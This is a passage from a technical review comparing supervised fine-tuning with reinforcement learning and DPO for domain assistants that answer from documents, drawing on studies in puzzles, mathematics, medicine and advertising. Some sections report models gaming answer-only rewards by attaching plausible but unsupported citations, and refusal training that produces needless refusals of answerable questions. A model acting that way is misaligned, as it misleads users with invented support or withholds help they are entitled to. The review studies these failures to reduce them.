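| SFT, answers only | 98% | 0% | 39% |
| SFT, varied instructions | 91% | 88% | 32% |
| SFT, with reasoning | 100% | 58% | 46% |
| SFT, varied instructions and reasoning | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| Short SFT, then reinforcement learning | 90% | 67% | 27% |

SFT with both varied instructions and reasoning also beat reinforcement learning in all but one of the card tests. The exception was a Llama model playing with five cards instead of four, which scored 37% after reinforcement learning and 23% after SFT.

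These results are strong evidence that fixed instructions caused the collapse on new commands, but weaker evidence that SFT can replace reinforcement learning. The reasoning in the demonstrations came from a Qwen3-8B model that the researchers had first trained on each task by reinforcement learning, so the SFT models were imitating that model's output. The reinforcement-learning baseline may also have been poor. With Llama, it solved only 43% of the original Sokoban puzzles, far fewer than any SFT version, which suggests that the training had partly failed.

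### Mathematics with matched training data

In a later reply, *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the amount of data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve other kinds of task, including science questions and planning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 on the other tasks. SFT on one correct solution per problem did about as well in mathematics but worse on the other tasks.

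That comparison favours reinforcement learning, because it lets the model learn from eight attempts at every problem. Hou and colleagues therefore enlarged the SFT data in steps:

- **One correct solution per problem**, about 15,000 examples, gave clearly weaker results than reinforcement learning on the other tasks.
- **As many correct solutions as reinforcement learning had produced**, about 39,000 examples, brought SFT to slightly below it.
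- **As many attempts in total**, about 138,000 examples, brought SFT level. Some 98,000 of these ended in a wrong answer, though they may have contained useful steps.

The source of the solutions mattered too. With one solution per problem, solutions written by the reinforcement-learning version of the same model worked better than solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-14B. A 70/30 mixture of the two worked better than either alone. With the full 138,000 examples and a 90/10 mixture, SFT did better than reinforcement learning on the other tasks.

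Hou and colleagues think that large datasets help because they include rare ways of solving a problem. They used a language model to label the methods in the solutions and found 138, most of them uncommon. Models trained on more solutions per problem used the rare methods more often on unrelated tasks, and got more questions right with them. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle both images and text, also attributes the generalization gap between RL and SFT to the data, and proposes filtering the SFT examples to close it.

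Part of the gap may come from how the models format their answers rather than how well they reason. On MMLU-Pro, a test with up to ten options per question, the reinforcement-learning model scored 45.7, but the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1, far below the 10 or so expected from random guessing. The fine-tuned model is good at mathematics, so it is probably writing its answers in a form that the test's program doesn't recognise. This would be another failure to follow new instructions, like the one in Sokoban.

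As in the puzzle study, the best SFT data came mostly from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The two replies undermine the idea that SFT can only memorise. They also suggest that somebody has to run reinforcement learning before SFT can pass on much of the benefit. A domain team can use a published model for this in mathematics, but no such model exists for its own mortgage terms.

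### Puzzles, mathematics and customer questions

The finding about fixed instructions applies to domain assistants more directly than anything else in this debate. A team usually writes one prompt and puts it in front of every demonstration. Suppose a bank's prompt gives a telephone number for complaints, and the demonstrations repeat it. SFT then doesn't train the model to read the number from the prompt, and if the bank changes the number, the assistant may go on giving the old one. The same could happen with a fee that is identical in every demonstration. Varying the numbers, the instructions and the layout of the documents across the training examples would mean the model had to read them to answer correctly, and this costs much less than building a reward model.

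We can infer very little about a bank's assistant from the size of the advantage in these experiments. Customer service lacks the exact rewards that puzzles have. A model can also work out an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it has no way to work out an unfamiliar fee. When asked about one, it should find the page that lists it or decline to answer, and none of the transfer experiments gave any credit for declining.

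Some customer questions need reasoning. For example, a borrower in year two may ask what it would cost to repay half the loan, when the terms allow repayment of 10% a year without a fee and include a special rule for people moving house. The evidence from mathematics is somewhat relevant to such questions, and it suggests that a team using SFT should include several worked solutions to each problem, using different methods. The team should also test the model on questions that combine the rules in ways the demonstrations do not, because the SFT models in these studies did very well on familiar problems but worse when the instructions changed.

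## Experiments on answering from documents and declining when they fall short

In experiments, supplying documents has reduced SFT's weakness less than theory suggests it should. SFT teaches a model to find and quote the right passage, but it has been much less reliable at teaching a model to decline when that passage is missing. Reinforcement learning has done better at teaching models to decline, although rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to ignore the documents it retrieves.

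### Demonstrations that include passages

A well-known recipe is retrieval-augmented fine-tuning, which Zhang, Patil and colleagues introduced in *RAFT* (2024). It builds each demonstration in four steps:

1. Take a question and a passage that answers it.
2. Add distractors, which are passages that don't help. Zhang and colleagues used four.
3. Have a stronger model, in this case GPT-4, write an answer that reasons step by step and copies the sentences it relies on word for word.
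4. Fine-tune with the question and all the passages as input and this answer as the target.

In one demonstration, the question is which city the Oberoi family's hotel company has its head office in. One passage links the family to the Oberoi Group, another describes a hotel in Jakarta, and a third puts the group's head office in Delhi. The target answer quotes the two useful passages, leaves out the one about Jakarta, and concludes "Delhi".

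Zhang and colleagues compared this with SFT on questions and answers alone, using Llama 2 7B. Their tests included yes-or-no questions about medical research (PubMedQA), questions that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), and requests for code that calls one of three software libraries.

| Model | PubMedQA | HotpotQA | Hugging Face | Torch Hub | TensorFlow Hub |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
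| Llama 2, given passages | 58.8 | 0.03 | 26.4 | 8.6 | 43.1 |
| SFT on bare answers, no passages in test | 59.7 | 6.4 | 61.1 | 84.9 | 86.6 |
| SFT on bare answers, given passages in test | 71.6 | 4.4 | 42.6 | 82.8 | 60.3 |
| RAFT, given passages | 73.3 | 35.3 | 74.0 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| GPT-3.5, given passages | 71.6 | 41.5 | 29.1 | 60.2 | 65.6 |

After SFT on answers alone, without passages, the model often did worse when it was also given passages. On TensorFlow Hub, its score dropped by 26 points. A team that fine-tunes on old questions and answers and adds a search step later could easily have the same problem.

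RAFT avoided the problem, but some results in the table overstate its benefit. Unmodified Llama 2 scored close to zero on HotpotQA largely because it wrote its answers in the wrong style, so much of RAFT's gain over it does not come from better reading. On Torch Hub and TensorFlow Hub, RAFT did no better than plain SFT with no passages at all, which suggests that the model had simply learned those libraries. The clearest gains are on HotpotQA and Hugging Face, and the quoted reasoning accounts for a good part of them. When Zhang and colleagues trained on the short answers alone, the scores fell to 25.6 on HotpotQA and 59.1 on Hugging Face.

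RAFT also removes the relevant passage from some training examples but keeps the same target answer, so that the model memorises the answer. A bank should probably not copy this. For the mortgage question, it would mean showing the model five pages about credit cards and training it to reply "2%", which is Schulman's "Solo" example with irrelevant pages added. Across three datasets, the best share of examples with the relevant passage ranged from 40% to 100%, in tests that always supplied that passage. The scores count only right answers, so they don't measure how often such a model invents a fee.

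*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still presents RAFT as a way to combine retrieval with fine-tuning, but its version keeps the relevant passage in every example. The guide lists acknowledging uncertainty among the goals of such training. However, neither this version nor the original includes an example of the model declining to answer, so it's hard to see how the model would learn to.

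*Document Retrieval Augmented Fine-Tuning (DRAFT) for safety-critical software assessments* (Bolton, Sheikhfathollahi and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method for people who check railway software against a safety standard. The assistant searches a project's documents and the standard separately. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 3,422 examples, each with one to four relevant passages from the project, plus distractors where there was room. GPT-4o wrote the target answers. Human assessors reviewed about a tenth of the examples and changed about 30% of the answers they reviewed, including major changes to about 5%. The team left the rest unreviewed, so if the sample was typical, about 150 answers that needed major changes stayed in the training data.

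An assessor then rated answers to 56 new questions without knowing which model had written them. The average score was 6.50 out of 10 for the original model and 6.98 for the fine-tuned one. With one rater and so few questions, some of that gain could be luck. The changes in behaviour are more informative than the scores. The original model tended to discuss every passage it received, relevant or not, and the fine-tuned model stopped doing this. The fine-tuned model also sometimes hesitated to make reasonable assumptions when the documents were incomplete, even though every demonstration had contained relevant evidence. Bolton and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may not be worth the cost for organisations that can use the strongest models.

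### Imitation and preference training for cited answers

Neither RAFT nor DRAFT compared SFT with reward-based training. Two older systems did have both, and both could cite their sources.

OpenAI's WebGPT (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) answered questions using a text-only web browser. It could search, follow links and save extracts, from which it then wrote an answer. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 6,000 recordings of people doing the same task. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used about 16,000 of them to train a reward model.

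They used the reward model in two separate ways. One was ordinary reinforcement learning, which changes the model. The other, called best-of-$n$ or rejection sampling, leaves the SFT model as it is, has it write $n$ answers to each question and shows the user the one with the highest score. If each answer has probability $p$ of being good, and the reward model can always recognise a good one, the user gets a good answer with probability

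$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

With $p = 0.3$ and four attempts, the chance of at least one good answer is 76%. Real reward models make mistakes, so the gain is smaller in practice, and the method can't help if the SFT model never writes a good answer.

People preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time, and the best of 64 SFT answers to a single one 68% of the time. Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 sampling did little better than best-of-64 sampling alone. To explain these results, Nakano and colleagues suggest that sampling lets the system visit many more websites and judge them with hindsight, while reinforcement learning makes the model's answers less varied and is more likely to exploit errors in the reward model.

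They also closed much of the gap they had originally seen between the SFT model and reinforcement learning by tuning only the number of passes over the SFT data and the sampling temperature. Other comparisons in this literature may not have tuned SFT as carefully.

These preferences do not measure faithfulness, because raters weighed accuracy along with coherence and usefulness, and the researchers found that raters struggled to spot subtle hallucinations. WebGPT also almost always tried to answer the questions in TruthfulQA, whereas GPT-3 replied "I have no comment" to 49% of them when its prompt encouraged caution.

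DeepMind's GopherCite supports each answer with a word-for-word quotation. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) started without human-written demonstrations, instead prompting Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write tens of thousands of answers with quotations. Raters checked whether each answer was a plausible reply and whether the quotation supported it, and about 5,000 good examples went into the first round of SFT. Training lasted only 60 steps, less than one pass over the data, to keep the model's general abilities intact. The trained model quoted perfectly about 75% of the time, and constraining its output could force the remaining quotations to match the source.

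Menick and colleagues then trained a reward model on human comparisons and used it for both reinforcement learning and best-of-$n$ selection. Their results match WebGPT's on how reinforcement learning and SFT compare once a reward model picks among several answers. Raters judged the final system's answers plausible and supported for 80% of questions in a factual set and 67% in a set that called for explanations.

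GopherCite uses the same reward model to decline questions when even its best answer scores below a threshold. When it declined the lowest-scoring third, the share of good answers among the rest rose from 80% to 90% on the factual set and from 67% to 80% on the explanation set. Per 100 factual questions, that means about 13 fewer bad answers and 20 fewer good ones, which is worthwhile only if the harm from a bad answer is more than 1.5 times the benefit of a good one. Per 100 explanation questions, it means about 20 fewer bad answers and 13 fewer good ones, so the harm need only be more than about 0.7 times the benefit.

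This is a useful compromise for a team that wants to avoid reinforcement learning. The team can keep its SFT model, add a reward model that scores drafts, and adjust the threshold later without retraining either model. It would still have to collect the comparisons, and generating many drafts makes every answer slower and more expensive.

### Refusal-aware fine-tuning

SFT can also teach abstention directly. The best-known method is R-Tuning, from 2024. The team first asks the model every question in the training set and marks the ones it gets wrong. It then replaces the target answers to those questions with "I don't know", leaves the other targets unchanged, and runs ordinary SFT on the whole set. Kang and colleagues did something similar in their closed-book experiment, and it worked well.

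*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether training a model to decline questions it can't answer still works when the model receives documents. The researchers used short factual questions, sorted by what the model already knew using a method from Gekhman and colleagues. The model answered with no documents, with ten irrelevant passages, or with one relevant passage among nine irrelevant ones.

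Before any extra training, calibration was much better when the documents included a relevant passage. The researchers measured confidence by sampling 16 answers and checking how often they agreed. They measured calibration with the Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, where 0 is perfect. On English questions, the score was 0.127 with no documents, 0.192 with ten irrelevant passages and 0.026 with one relevant passage among ten. Increasing the number of irrelevant passages from nine to nineteen made little difference as long as the relevant one was there.

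They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B with R-Tuning and with several variants that included passages in the training examples. The percentages below are for Chinese questions and come from their figures for precision and refusal.

| Training | Ten irrelevant passages: right / wrong / declined | One relevant passage among ten: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 / 53 / 36 | 86 / 14 / 0 |
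| R-Tuning | 8 / 20 / 72 | 79 / 14 / 7 |
| SFT with irrelevant passages only | 33 / 24 / 42 | 64 / 13 / 23 |
| SFT with both kinds of example | 41 / 53 / 6 | 83 / 17 / 0 |

Zhou, Huang and colleagues conclude that R-Tuning makes over-refusal worse. Among questions the model could answer from memory, R-Tuning raised the refusal rate from 35.5% to 67.8% when all the passages were irrelevant. This is a fair criticism for a general chatbot, but a bank doesn't want its assistant to answer from memory when the search has failed. By that standard, R-Tuning did quite well, cutting wrong answers from 53% to 20%.

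R-Tuning was supposed to teach the model to decline questions it couldn't answer from memory, but it mostly taught the model to decline more often. About half the questions were of that kind, and only 52% of the refusals fell on them, hardly more than chance would give. The model also declined 7% of questions when it was given the answer, while the untrained model declined none.

The other variants' results depended heavily on the training examples. One variant was trained with only irrelevant passages, and its target was the right answer if the model could give it from memory and "I don't know" otherwise. This taught the model to rely on memory and ignore the documents, so it declined 23% of questions that a supplied passage answered. Adding examples with a relevant passage, where the target was always the right answer, fixed this but nearly eliminated refusals.

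None of these variants used the simplest rule for a document-based assistant, which is to answer if the passages contain the answer and decline if they don't, regardless of what the model remembers. A demonstrator can apply that rule without testing the model, and the banking team's refusal examples follow it. So the study is evidence against deriving refusals from a model's memory and then using them with documents, but it did not test the bank's method.

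### Rewards that separate abstentions from errors

Reinforcement learning can evaluate abstentions during training. R-Tuning fixes its labels at the start, so a question's target can remain "I don't know" even after the model becomes able to answer it. In *FaithRL*, Gui, Li and colleagues (2026) give this as a reason refusal-aware SFT tends to make models too cautious. They compared refusal-aware SFT with several kinds of reinforcement learning on questions that need facts from more than one document.

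Their test is one of the closest to the problem a bank faces. They used three benchmarks. MuSiQue already contains questions that the supplied documents can't answer. For HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers created such questions by removing exactly one necessary document. The remaining documents are still on topic, so the model has to detect the gap in the reasoning rather than just match keywords.

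All the reinforcement-learning methods here reward a proper refusal, but they differ in how they treat mistakes. Plain GRPO gives 1 for the right response, which is "I don't know" when a document is missing, and 0 for anything else. TruthRL scores a right answer highest, an abstention in the middle and a hallucination lowest. FaithRL sets the rewards from the model's own record before training:

$$R = \begin{cases} +y_0 & \text{right answer or proper refusal} \\ 0 & \text{needless refusal} \\ -x_0 & \text{hallucination} \end{cases}$$

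Here $x_0$ is the share of questions that the original model handled correctly, and $y_0$ is the share on which it hallucinated. For Llama 3.1 8B, these were 54.1% and 32.8% on MuSiQue, the source of the training questions. The penalty for a hallucination would then be 1.65 times the reward for a right answer, so the abstention threshold means the model should answer only when it is at least 62% confident. The penalty is larger for a model that rarely hallucinates to begin with.

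FaithRL also checks the reasoning. A verifier decides whether each step relies only on the evidence the question requires. Training then rewards only the supported steps in responses that score above their group's average, and penalizes only the unsupported steps in responses that score below it.

The table gives averages over the three benchmarks. "Correct" includes proper refusals. The rate of needless refusals is 100% minus the other two figures. CRaFT is a later version of refusal-aware SFT meant to reduce over-refusal.

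| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: correct / hallucinated / needlessly declined | Qwen2.5-7B: correct / hallucinated / needlessly declined |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 62.3 / 30.4 / 7.3 | 67.8 / 16.2 / 16.0 |
| R-Tuning (SFT) | 62.3 / 12.0 / 25.7 | 63.2 / 16.9 / 19.9 |
| CRaFT (SFT) | 57.1 / 10.4 / 32.5 | 58.0 / 8.8 / 33.2 |
| GRPO | 80.7 / 16.1 / 3.2 | 82.8 / 14.4 / 2.8 |
| TruthRL | 81.2 / 13.1 / 5.7 | 82.2 / 9.3 / 8.5 |
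| FaithRL | 84.3 / 9.8 / 5.9 | 82.4 / 7.3 / 10.3 |

With Llama, R-Tuning cut hallucinations by more than half but left the share of correct responses unchanged, because the model mostly replaced wrong answers with needless refusals. With Qwen, it didn't reduce hallucinations. Every reinforcement learning method in the table raised the share of correct responses by at least 14 points, and FaithRL produced the fewest or nearly the fewest hallucinations of all the methods, with far fewer refusals than CRaFT.

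The averages slightly understate how well R-Tuning did. On MuSiQue, it raised Llama's correct responses from 54.1% to 65.8% and hallucinated slightly less than GRPO (12.4% against 13.1%). Its losses came mainly on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where correctness fell by 12 points. A bank would train and use its assistant in the same field, so the MuSiQue result may be the better guide. Even on MuSiQue, though, GRPO got 79.7% right, and R-Tuning needlessly declined about 22% of the questions.

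TruthRL's gains also shrank on the other benchmarks. With Llama, it cut the hallucination rate by 70% on MuSiQue but by only 52% on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 47% on HotpotQA, where the model still hallucinated on 18% of questions. FaithRL's gains shrank less, with cuts of 73%, 63% and 66% on the same benchmarks. Gui and colleagues' claim that FaithRL's loss outside the training set is negligible holds only for Llama. With Qwen, FaithRL's combined score for correctness and hallucination fell from 59.3 on MuSiQue to 42.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

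Both parts of FaithRL seem necessary. For Qwen, adding only the new rewards to GRPO reduced hallucinations from 14.4% to 8.8% but lowered correctness by 3 points. Adding only the step check lowered correctness by 5 points. Adding both reduced hallucinations to 7.3% with almost no loss of correctness. However, the method needs a dataset that records which documents each question requires. A bank could have staff mark the relevant pages, which is also most of the work of writing good demonstrations.

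The comparison omits a stronger form of SFT. R-Tuning and CRaFT choose their refusal examples based on what the model fails on. Gui and colleagues didn't test SFT on examples with quoted reasoning when the documents suffice and "I don't know" when one is missing, so their results favour reinforcement learning only over two particular SFT recipes.

### Right answers with invented support

The strongest counter-evidence comes from medicine. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B to search clinical guidelines, a medical database and research abstracts, write a summary with numbered citations, and then answer a question. They first used SFT on 38,000 examples from stronger models, keeping only those with a correct answer and claims that the evidence supported. They then used GRPO with two different rewards.

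| Training | Correct answers | Claims uncited or unsupported by their citation | Coverage of physicians' key evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 69.6% | 16.5% | 65.1 |
| SFT, then reward for the answer only | 74.6% | 31.8% | 58.7 |
| SFT, then reward that requires support | 75.1% | 4.7% | 82.6 |

Rewarding the model only for its answers made it more accurate but nearly doubled its unsupported claims. It had learned to answer from memory and then attach citations that looked right. Chen, Zhang and Cai give the example of an assistant that recommends a suitable heart drug but says it reduces an event by 38% when the trial found 14%. A doctor who checked only the recommendation would miss the error.

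The researchers also replaced the retrieved passages with irrelevant text. Accuracy fell by 17 points for the model whose reward required support, but by 5 points for the model rewarded only for answers, which confirms that the latter had not been relying much on the passages.

That better reward withholds credit for a right answer unless every claim has support. Leaving out smaller terms for the quality and number of searches, it is

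$$R = g\,a + 0.5\,f$$

where $a$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 only if a separate checking model finds enough support for each claim in the source it cites. If all the claims pass, $f$ is their average level of support, and if any fails, $f$ is −0.5. A correct answer with an average support of 0.9 therefore earns 1.45, and a correct answer with one invented claim loses 0.25. When the researchers removed the condition $g$ but kept the rest, unsupported claims rose from 4.7% to 12.8%.

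This experiment gives a team that has chosen SFT evidence both for and against that choice. Careless reinforcement learning would have made its assistant less trustworthy while improving the accuracy score. But the SFT model still got about one claim in six wrong in this sense, even though it was trained only on demonstrations that had passed a check for support, and careful reinforcement learning removed most of those errors.

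Agents built for general web-style questions have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Correctness*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025) examined search agents trained with rewards only for the final answer. A judge model checked whether the reasoning after each search properly used the results. On HotpotQA, Search-R1's reasoning did so 56% of the time and DeSA-7B's only 16%, although the two agents were almost equally accurate.

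The researchers' own method, VERITAS, adds a small reward for using the retrieved evidence. Across seven benchmarks, the average score for evidence use rose from 0.608 to 0.697 and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the researchers applied the extra reward from the first step, evidence use reached 0.766 but accuracy fell back to 43.3%, so they introduced it only after one pass over the data. They measured evidence use only in agents trained with reinforcement learning, so their experiment, unlike the medical one, can't show that SFT would have done better.

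### When the search fails

No method here makes a model decline every time it should. FaithRL, the best of them at combining accuracy with few hallucinations, still hallucinated on 7% to 10% of questions. A team can add a check outside the model, which doesn't require reward-based training. Zhou, Huang and colleagues compared how consistent a model's sampled answers were with and without the documents. If the answers were consistent without the documents, the model answered from memory. If they weren't consistent enough either way, it declined. For the model fine-tuned on irrelevant passages, this raised the share of right answers and proper refusals from 62.0% to 72.9% when it was given ten irrelevant passages. A bank would want to leave out the option of answering from memory, which would probably lower that figure.

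A search that returns a convincing page with the wrong content is harder to guard against. Menick and colleagues warn that a supported claim can still be false, and that GopherCite sometimes chose misleading evidence even from authoritative sources. When asked whether a wish will come true if you dream of it, WebGPT found a source supporting the claim that the power of thought can make it happen. Nakano and colleagues point out that their training rewards references that raters find convincing, whether or not those references fairly represent the evidence.

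A bank controls its own document store, so it can keep out most nonsense, but it can't rule out last year's fee schedule or the terms of a similar mortgage. Training for faithfulness doesn't protect against such documents and may make things worse, since the medical model that relied most on its evidence also lost the most accuracy when the evidence was bad. An assistant that accurately quoted an outdated fee would pass the support checks in both GopherCite and MedAgent-R1.

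## Same-model comparisons in medicine and advertising

Few teams have trained the same model with SFT and with RLHF on a real domain task and published both results. The two most useful comparisons are a study of clinical tasks, which adds DPO to SFT, and Tencent's work on an advertising assistant, which adds reinforcement learning with automatic rewards. In both, the added training produced clear gains over SFT alone on some measures and little or no gain on others. Neither used classic RLHF, and the medical studies that used it or something close to it give weaker evidence.

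### Clinical tasks with and without DPO

Savage, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Methods for Large Language Models in Clinical Medicine*, fine-tuned two small instruct models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They used fewer than 5,000 training examples per task, because a single hospital could hardly collect more. For each task they kept the SFT model that did best on a separate development set, then trained it further with DPO. There were four tasks:

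- **Classification:** decide whether a short passage describes a urinary tract infection. The rule is explicit, since the patient must have both white blood cells in the urine and urinary symptoms.
- **Clinical reasoning:** answer medical exam questions about diagnosis and treatment, with the multiple-choice options removed. Physicians graded the answers.
- **Summarisation:** condense a hospital discharge note into two or three sentences. GPT-4 rated the summaries from 1 to 5.
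- **Triage:** sort patients' messages to Stanford clinics by urgency, and by whether a doctor or a medical assistant should reply. One physician decided the right answers.

For classification and triage, the study reports the F1 score. It combines precision $P$, the share of the cases a model puts in a category that belong there, with recall $R$, the share of the category's cases that the model finds:

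$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

| Task | Llama 3 8B: original / SFT / SFT then DPO | Mistral 7B: original / SFT / SFT then DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Classification (F1) | 0.63 / 0.98 / 0.95 | 0.73 / 0.97 / 0.97 |
| Clinical reasoning (right answers) | 7% / 28% / 36% | 22% / 33% / 40% |
| Summarisation (rating out of 5) | 4.11 / 4.21 / 4.34 | 3.93 / 3.98 / 4.08 |
| Triage, who should reply (F1) | 0.55 / 0.58 / 0.74 | 0.49 / 0.52 or 0.58 / 0.66 |
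| Triage, urgency (F1) | 0.81 / 0.79 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.87 / 0.85 |

The paper gives Mistral's SFT score for choosing who should reply as 0.52 in the abstract but 0.58 in the main text. The lower figure is more plausible because the text also reports a P value above 0.99 for the change from the original model's score of 0.49.

SFT on 300 examples was enough for the infection rule, and DPO did not improve on it. DPO did bring statistically significant gains in clinical reasoning, summarisation and three of the four triage comparisons. On the 410 exam questions, it added about 33 right answers for Llama and 29 for Mistral, but the DPO models still got at least 60% of the questions wrong. The grading gave no credit for declining to answer, so the study can't show whether DPO made the models more likely to decline when they didn't have the answer.

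DPO can also change a model's probabilities a great deal without changing many of its answers. *MedLLM* (2026) applied it to medical questions with a model of only 0.1 billion parameters. The gap between the log-probabilities of right and wrong answers widened sharply, but accuracy changed little.

### Missed urgent messages

*Fine Tuning Large Language Models for Medicine* (Savage, Ma and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the clinical study, breaks down the triage results by message type. The figures below show the share of messages of each type that the model sorted correctly.

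| Model | For a doctor | For an assistant | Urgent | Non-urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, original | 30% | 99% | 89% | 70% |
| Llama 3, SFT | 34% | 99% | 76% | 69% |
| Llama 3, SFT then DPO | 80% | 84% | 63% | 90% |
| Mistral, original | 20% | 94% | 63% | 85% |
| Mistral, SFT | 25% | 95% | 64% | 83% |
| Mistral, SFT then DPO | 64% | 89% | 76% | 78% |

The SFT version of Llama sent two thirds of the messages meant for doctors to an assistant, while the DPO version sent only a fifth. But the DPO version also sent 16% of the messages meant for assistants to a doctor, compared with 1% for the SFT version.

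The urgency results are more worrying. Llama's F1 score rose from 0.79 to 0.91 with DPO, but the share of urgent messages it caught fell from 76% to 63%. The original model had caught 89%. With a recall of 63%, the F1 score for urgent messages can't exceed 0.77 even with perfect precision, so the published 0.91 must mostly reflect the non-urgent messages. DPO also reduced Llama's false alarms. It had the opposite effect on Mistral, which caught more urgent messages but raised more false alarms, and Mistral's F1 score fell slightly. A clinic might well prefer the Mistral change despite the lower score.

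A bank that fine-tunes a model to spot reports of stolen cards would have the same problem with a single summary score. The bank should count missed reports separately.

### The wrong answers used for DPO

SFT and DPO used the same preferred answers, but DPO also had a rejected answer for every example, which gave it more to learn from. The source of those rejected answers affects how far each result applies elsewhere.

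For the exam questions, the rejected answer was a wrong option picked at random from the original multiple-choice question. Exam writers choose wrong options that a weak student might believe, so these pairs show which conditions are easy to confuse. This dataset already included plausible wrong answers, but a bank's help pages, for example, list only the correct fee. The model itself might not make the mistake in the randomly picked option, so pairs built from its own errors might have worked better.

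GPT-4 wrote the preferred summaries, Llama 2 7B wrote the rejected ones, and GPT-4 then judged the results. DPO therefore trained the models to write more like their judge and less like a weaker model. The gains over SFT were 0.13 and 0.10 points on a five-point scale, and some of that could be due to style. The ratings don't measure faithfulness separately, so they don't show whether the DPO summaries contained fewer invented details.

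The triage result is harder to explain, because each decision has only two possible labels. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the right label, and suppose the wrong label gets the rest. The SFT loss is $-\log p$. The DPO loss depends on

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} - \log \frac{p_0}{1-p_0}$$

where $p_0$ is the probability under the starting model. Both losses fall as $p$ rises towards one. Knowing that "non-urgent" is wrong adds nothing once the model knows that "urgent" is right, so DPO's advantage here can't come from extra information.

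After 1,300 labelled messages, SFT had raised the share of doctors' messages that Llama sorted correctly by only four points, which suggests that the SFT stage had not worked well. Better settings might have closed part of the gap, as they did when Nakano and colleagues retuned SFT for WebGPT. But Savage and colleagues tried several learning rates and chose the length of training based on when validation error levelled off, so running SFT for longer would probably not have been enough.

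Savage and colleagues suggest that SFT strengthens simple word associations, and that contrasting right with wrong answers lets a model recognise more complex patterns. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments don't test it. A useful control would have been a third model trained with SFT on demonstrations that include the same wrong answers, for example by explaining why a tempting diagnosis is mistaken.

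### The computing cost of DPO

On one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, 1,000 training steps for the infection rule took about 20 minutes with SFT and 50 with DPO. For summaries, they took about 50 minutes with SFT and 160 with DPO. DPO needs two to three times the computing resources of SFT according to the paper's abstract, and two to four times according to its main text.

A rough calculation gives a similar figure. Running an answer through a model takes one unit of computation, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about two more, so SFT uses three units per example. DPO learns from two answers, which takes six units, and needs the starting model's probabilities for both, which takes another two. The total of eight units is about 2.7 times as much computation as SFT uses.

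At the measured speeds, and with the same number of steps in each stage, running SFT and then DPO takes 3.5 times as long as SFT alone for the infection rule and 4.2 times as long for summaries. For a model this small, the extra time is only hours on one processor, so most of the effort DPO adds is in getting good preference pairs. The extra computation matters more for larger models. Savage and colleagues estimated in 2024 that fully fine-tuning a model with 70 billion parameters would need at least 16 such processors.

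### A task that neither method helped

The 2024 version of the study included a fifth task, which the published paper omits. The models had to find the cause of a patient's low blood sodium from three laboratory values. The 1,200 cases differed only in their numbers, and the three possible causes were equally common. Both original models scored 0.18. SFT left Llama at 0.18 and lowered Mistral to 0.16. DPO then raised Llama's score to 0.27, a change that could easily be due to chance, and did not improve Mistral's.

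A model that gave every patient the same diagnosis would score about 0.17, if the score is the average F1 over the three causes. So the models may have learned nothing about the numbers from 700 training examples. Training on wrong answers doesn't help much with a calculation the model can't do. A short program could apply a hospital's numerical cut-offs or calculate a bank's fee of 2% of the remaining balance.

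### Tencent's advertising assistant

Tencent's assistant answers advertisers' questions about topics such as account settings and advert approval rules. An invented web link is a particularly serious mistake because it can send a customer to a page that doesn't exist or isn't Tencent's. In *Towards Faithful Industrial RAG*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared three versions of Qwen3-32B: the original, one trained with SFT on 1,000 annotated dialogues, and one trained with SFT and then with GRPO on another 1,000 prompts. They tested each version with two kinds of retrieval.

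Plain retrieval searches for passages by keyword and by meaning, then reranks them. The other system adds a graph that links products, rules and procedures, so the search can follow connections between documents. For example, an answer about a restricted product may need a page on the product and another on the approval process, and the second page may share few words with the question. The graph runs alongside the ordinary search and, to save time, covers only the tenth of the knowledge base that past searches used most.

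For reinforcement learning, each answer earned an automatic reward with four parts:

$$R = R_f + R_s + 2R_a + 2R_h$$

- **Faithfulness ($R_f$):** a judge model compares the answer with a reference answer, taking the supplied material into account.
- **Style ($R_s$):** the judge rates tone, professionalism and format.
- **Safety ($R_a$):** the judge looks for breaches of platform policy and regulations.
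- **Valid links ($R_h$):** a program extracts every web address, rewards valid ones and penalises the rest. A link is valid if it appears in the retrieved documents. It is also valid if it starts with an approved prefix and the address responds normally or redirects.

Only the link check is exact, since a language model judges the other three parts. Safety and links count for more than the rest because their weights are doubled.

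Human experts then rated the answers' accuracy out of ten and counted an answer as hallucinated if any part of it was fabricated or unsupported.

| Model | Hallucinated, plain retrieval | Hallucinated, graph retrieval | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, original | 1.17% | 0.60% | 7.25 | 7.82 |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT | 1.17% | 0.47% | 7.50 | 8.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, SFT then GRPO | 0.17% | 0.13% | 7.85 | 8.26 |
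| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.77% | 0.30% | 7.82 | 8.37 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.57% | 0.23% | 7.94 | 8.39 |

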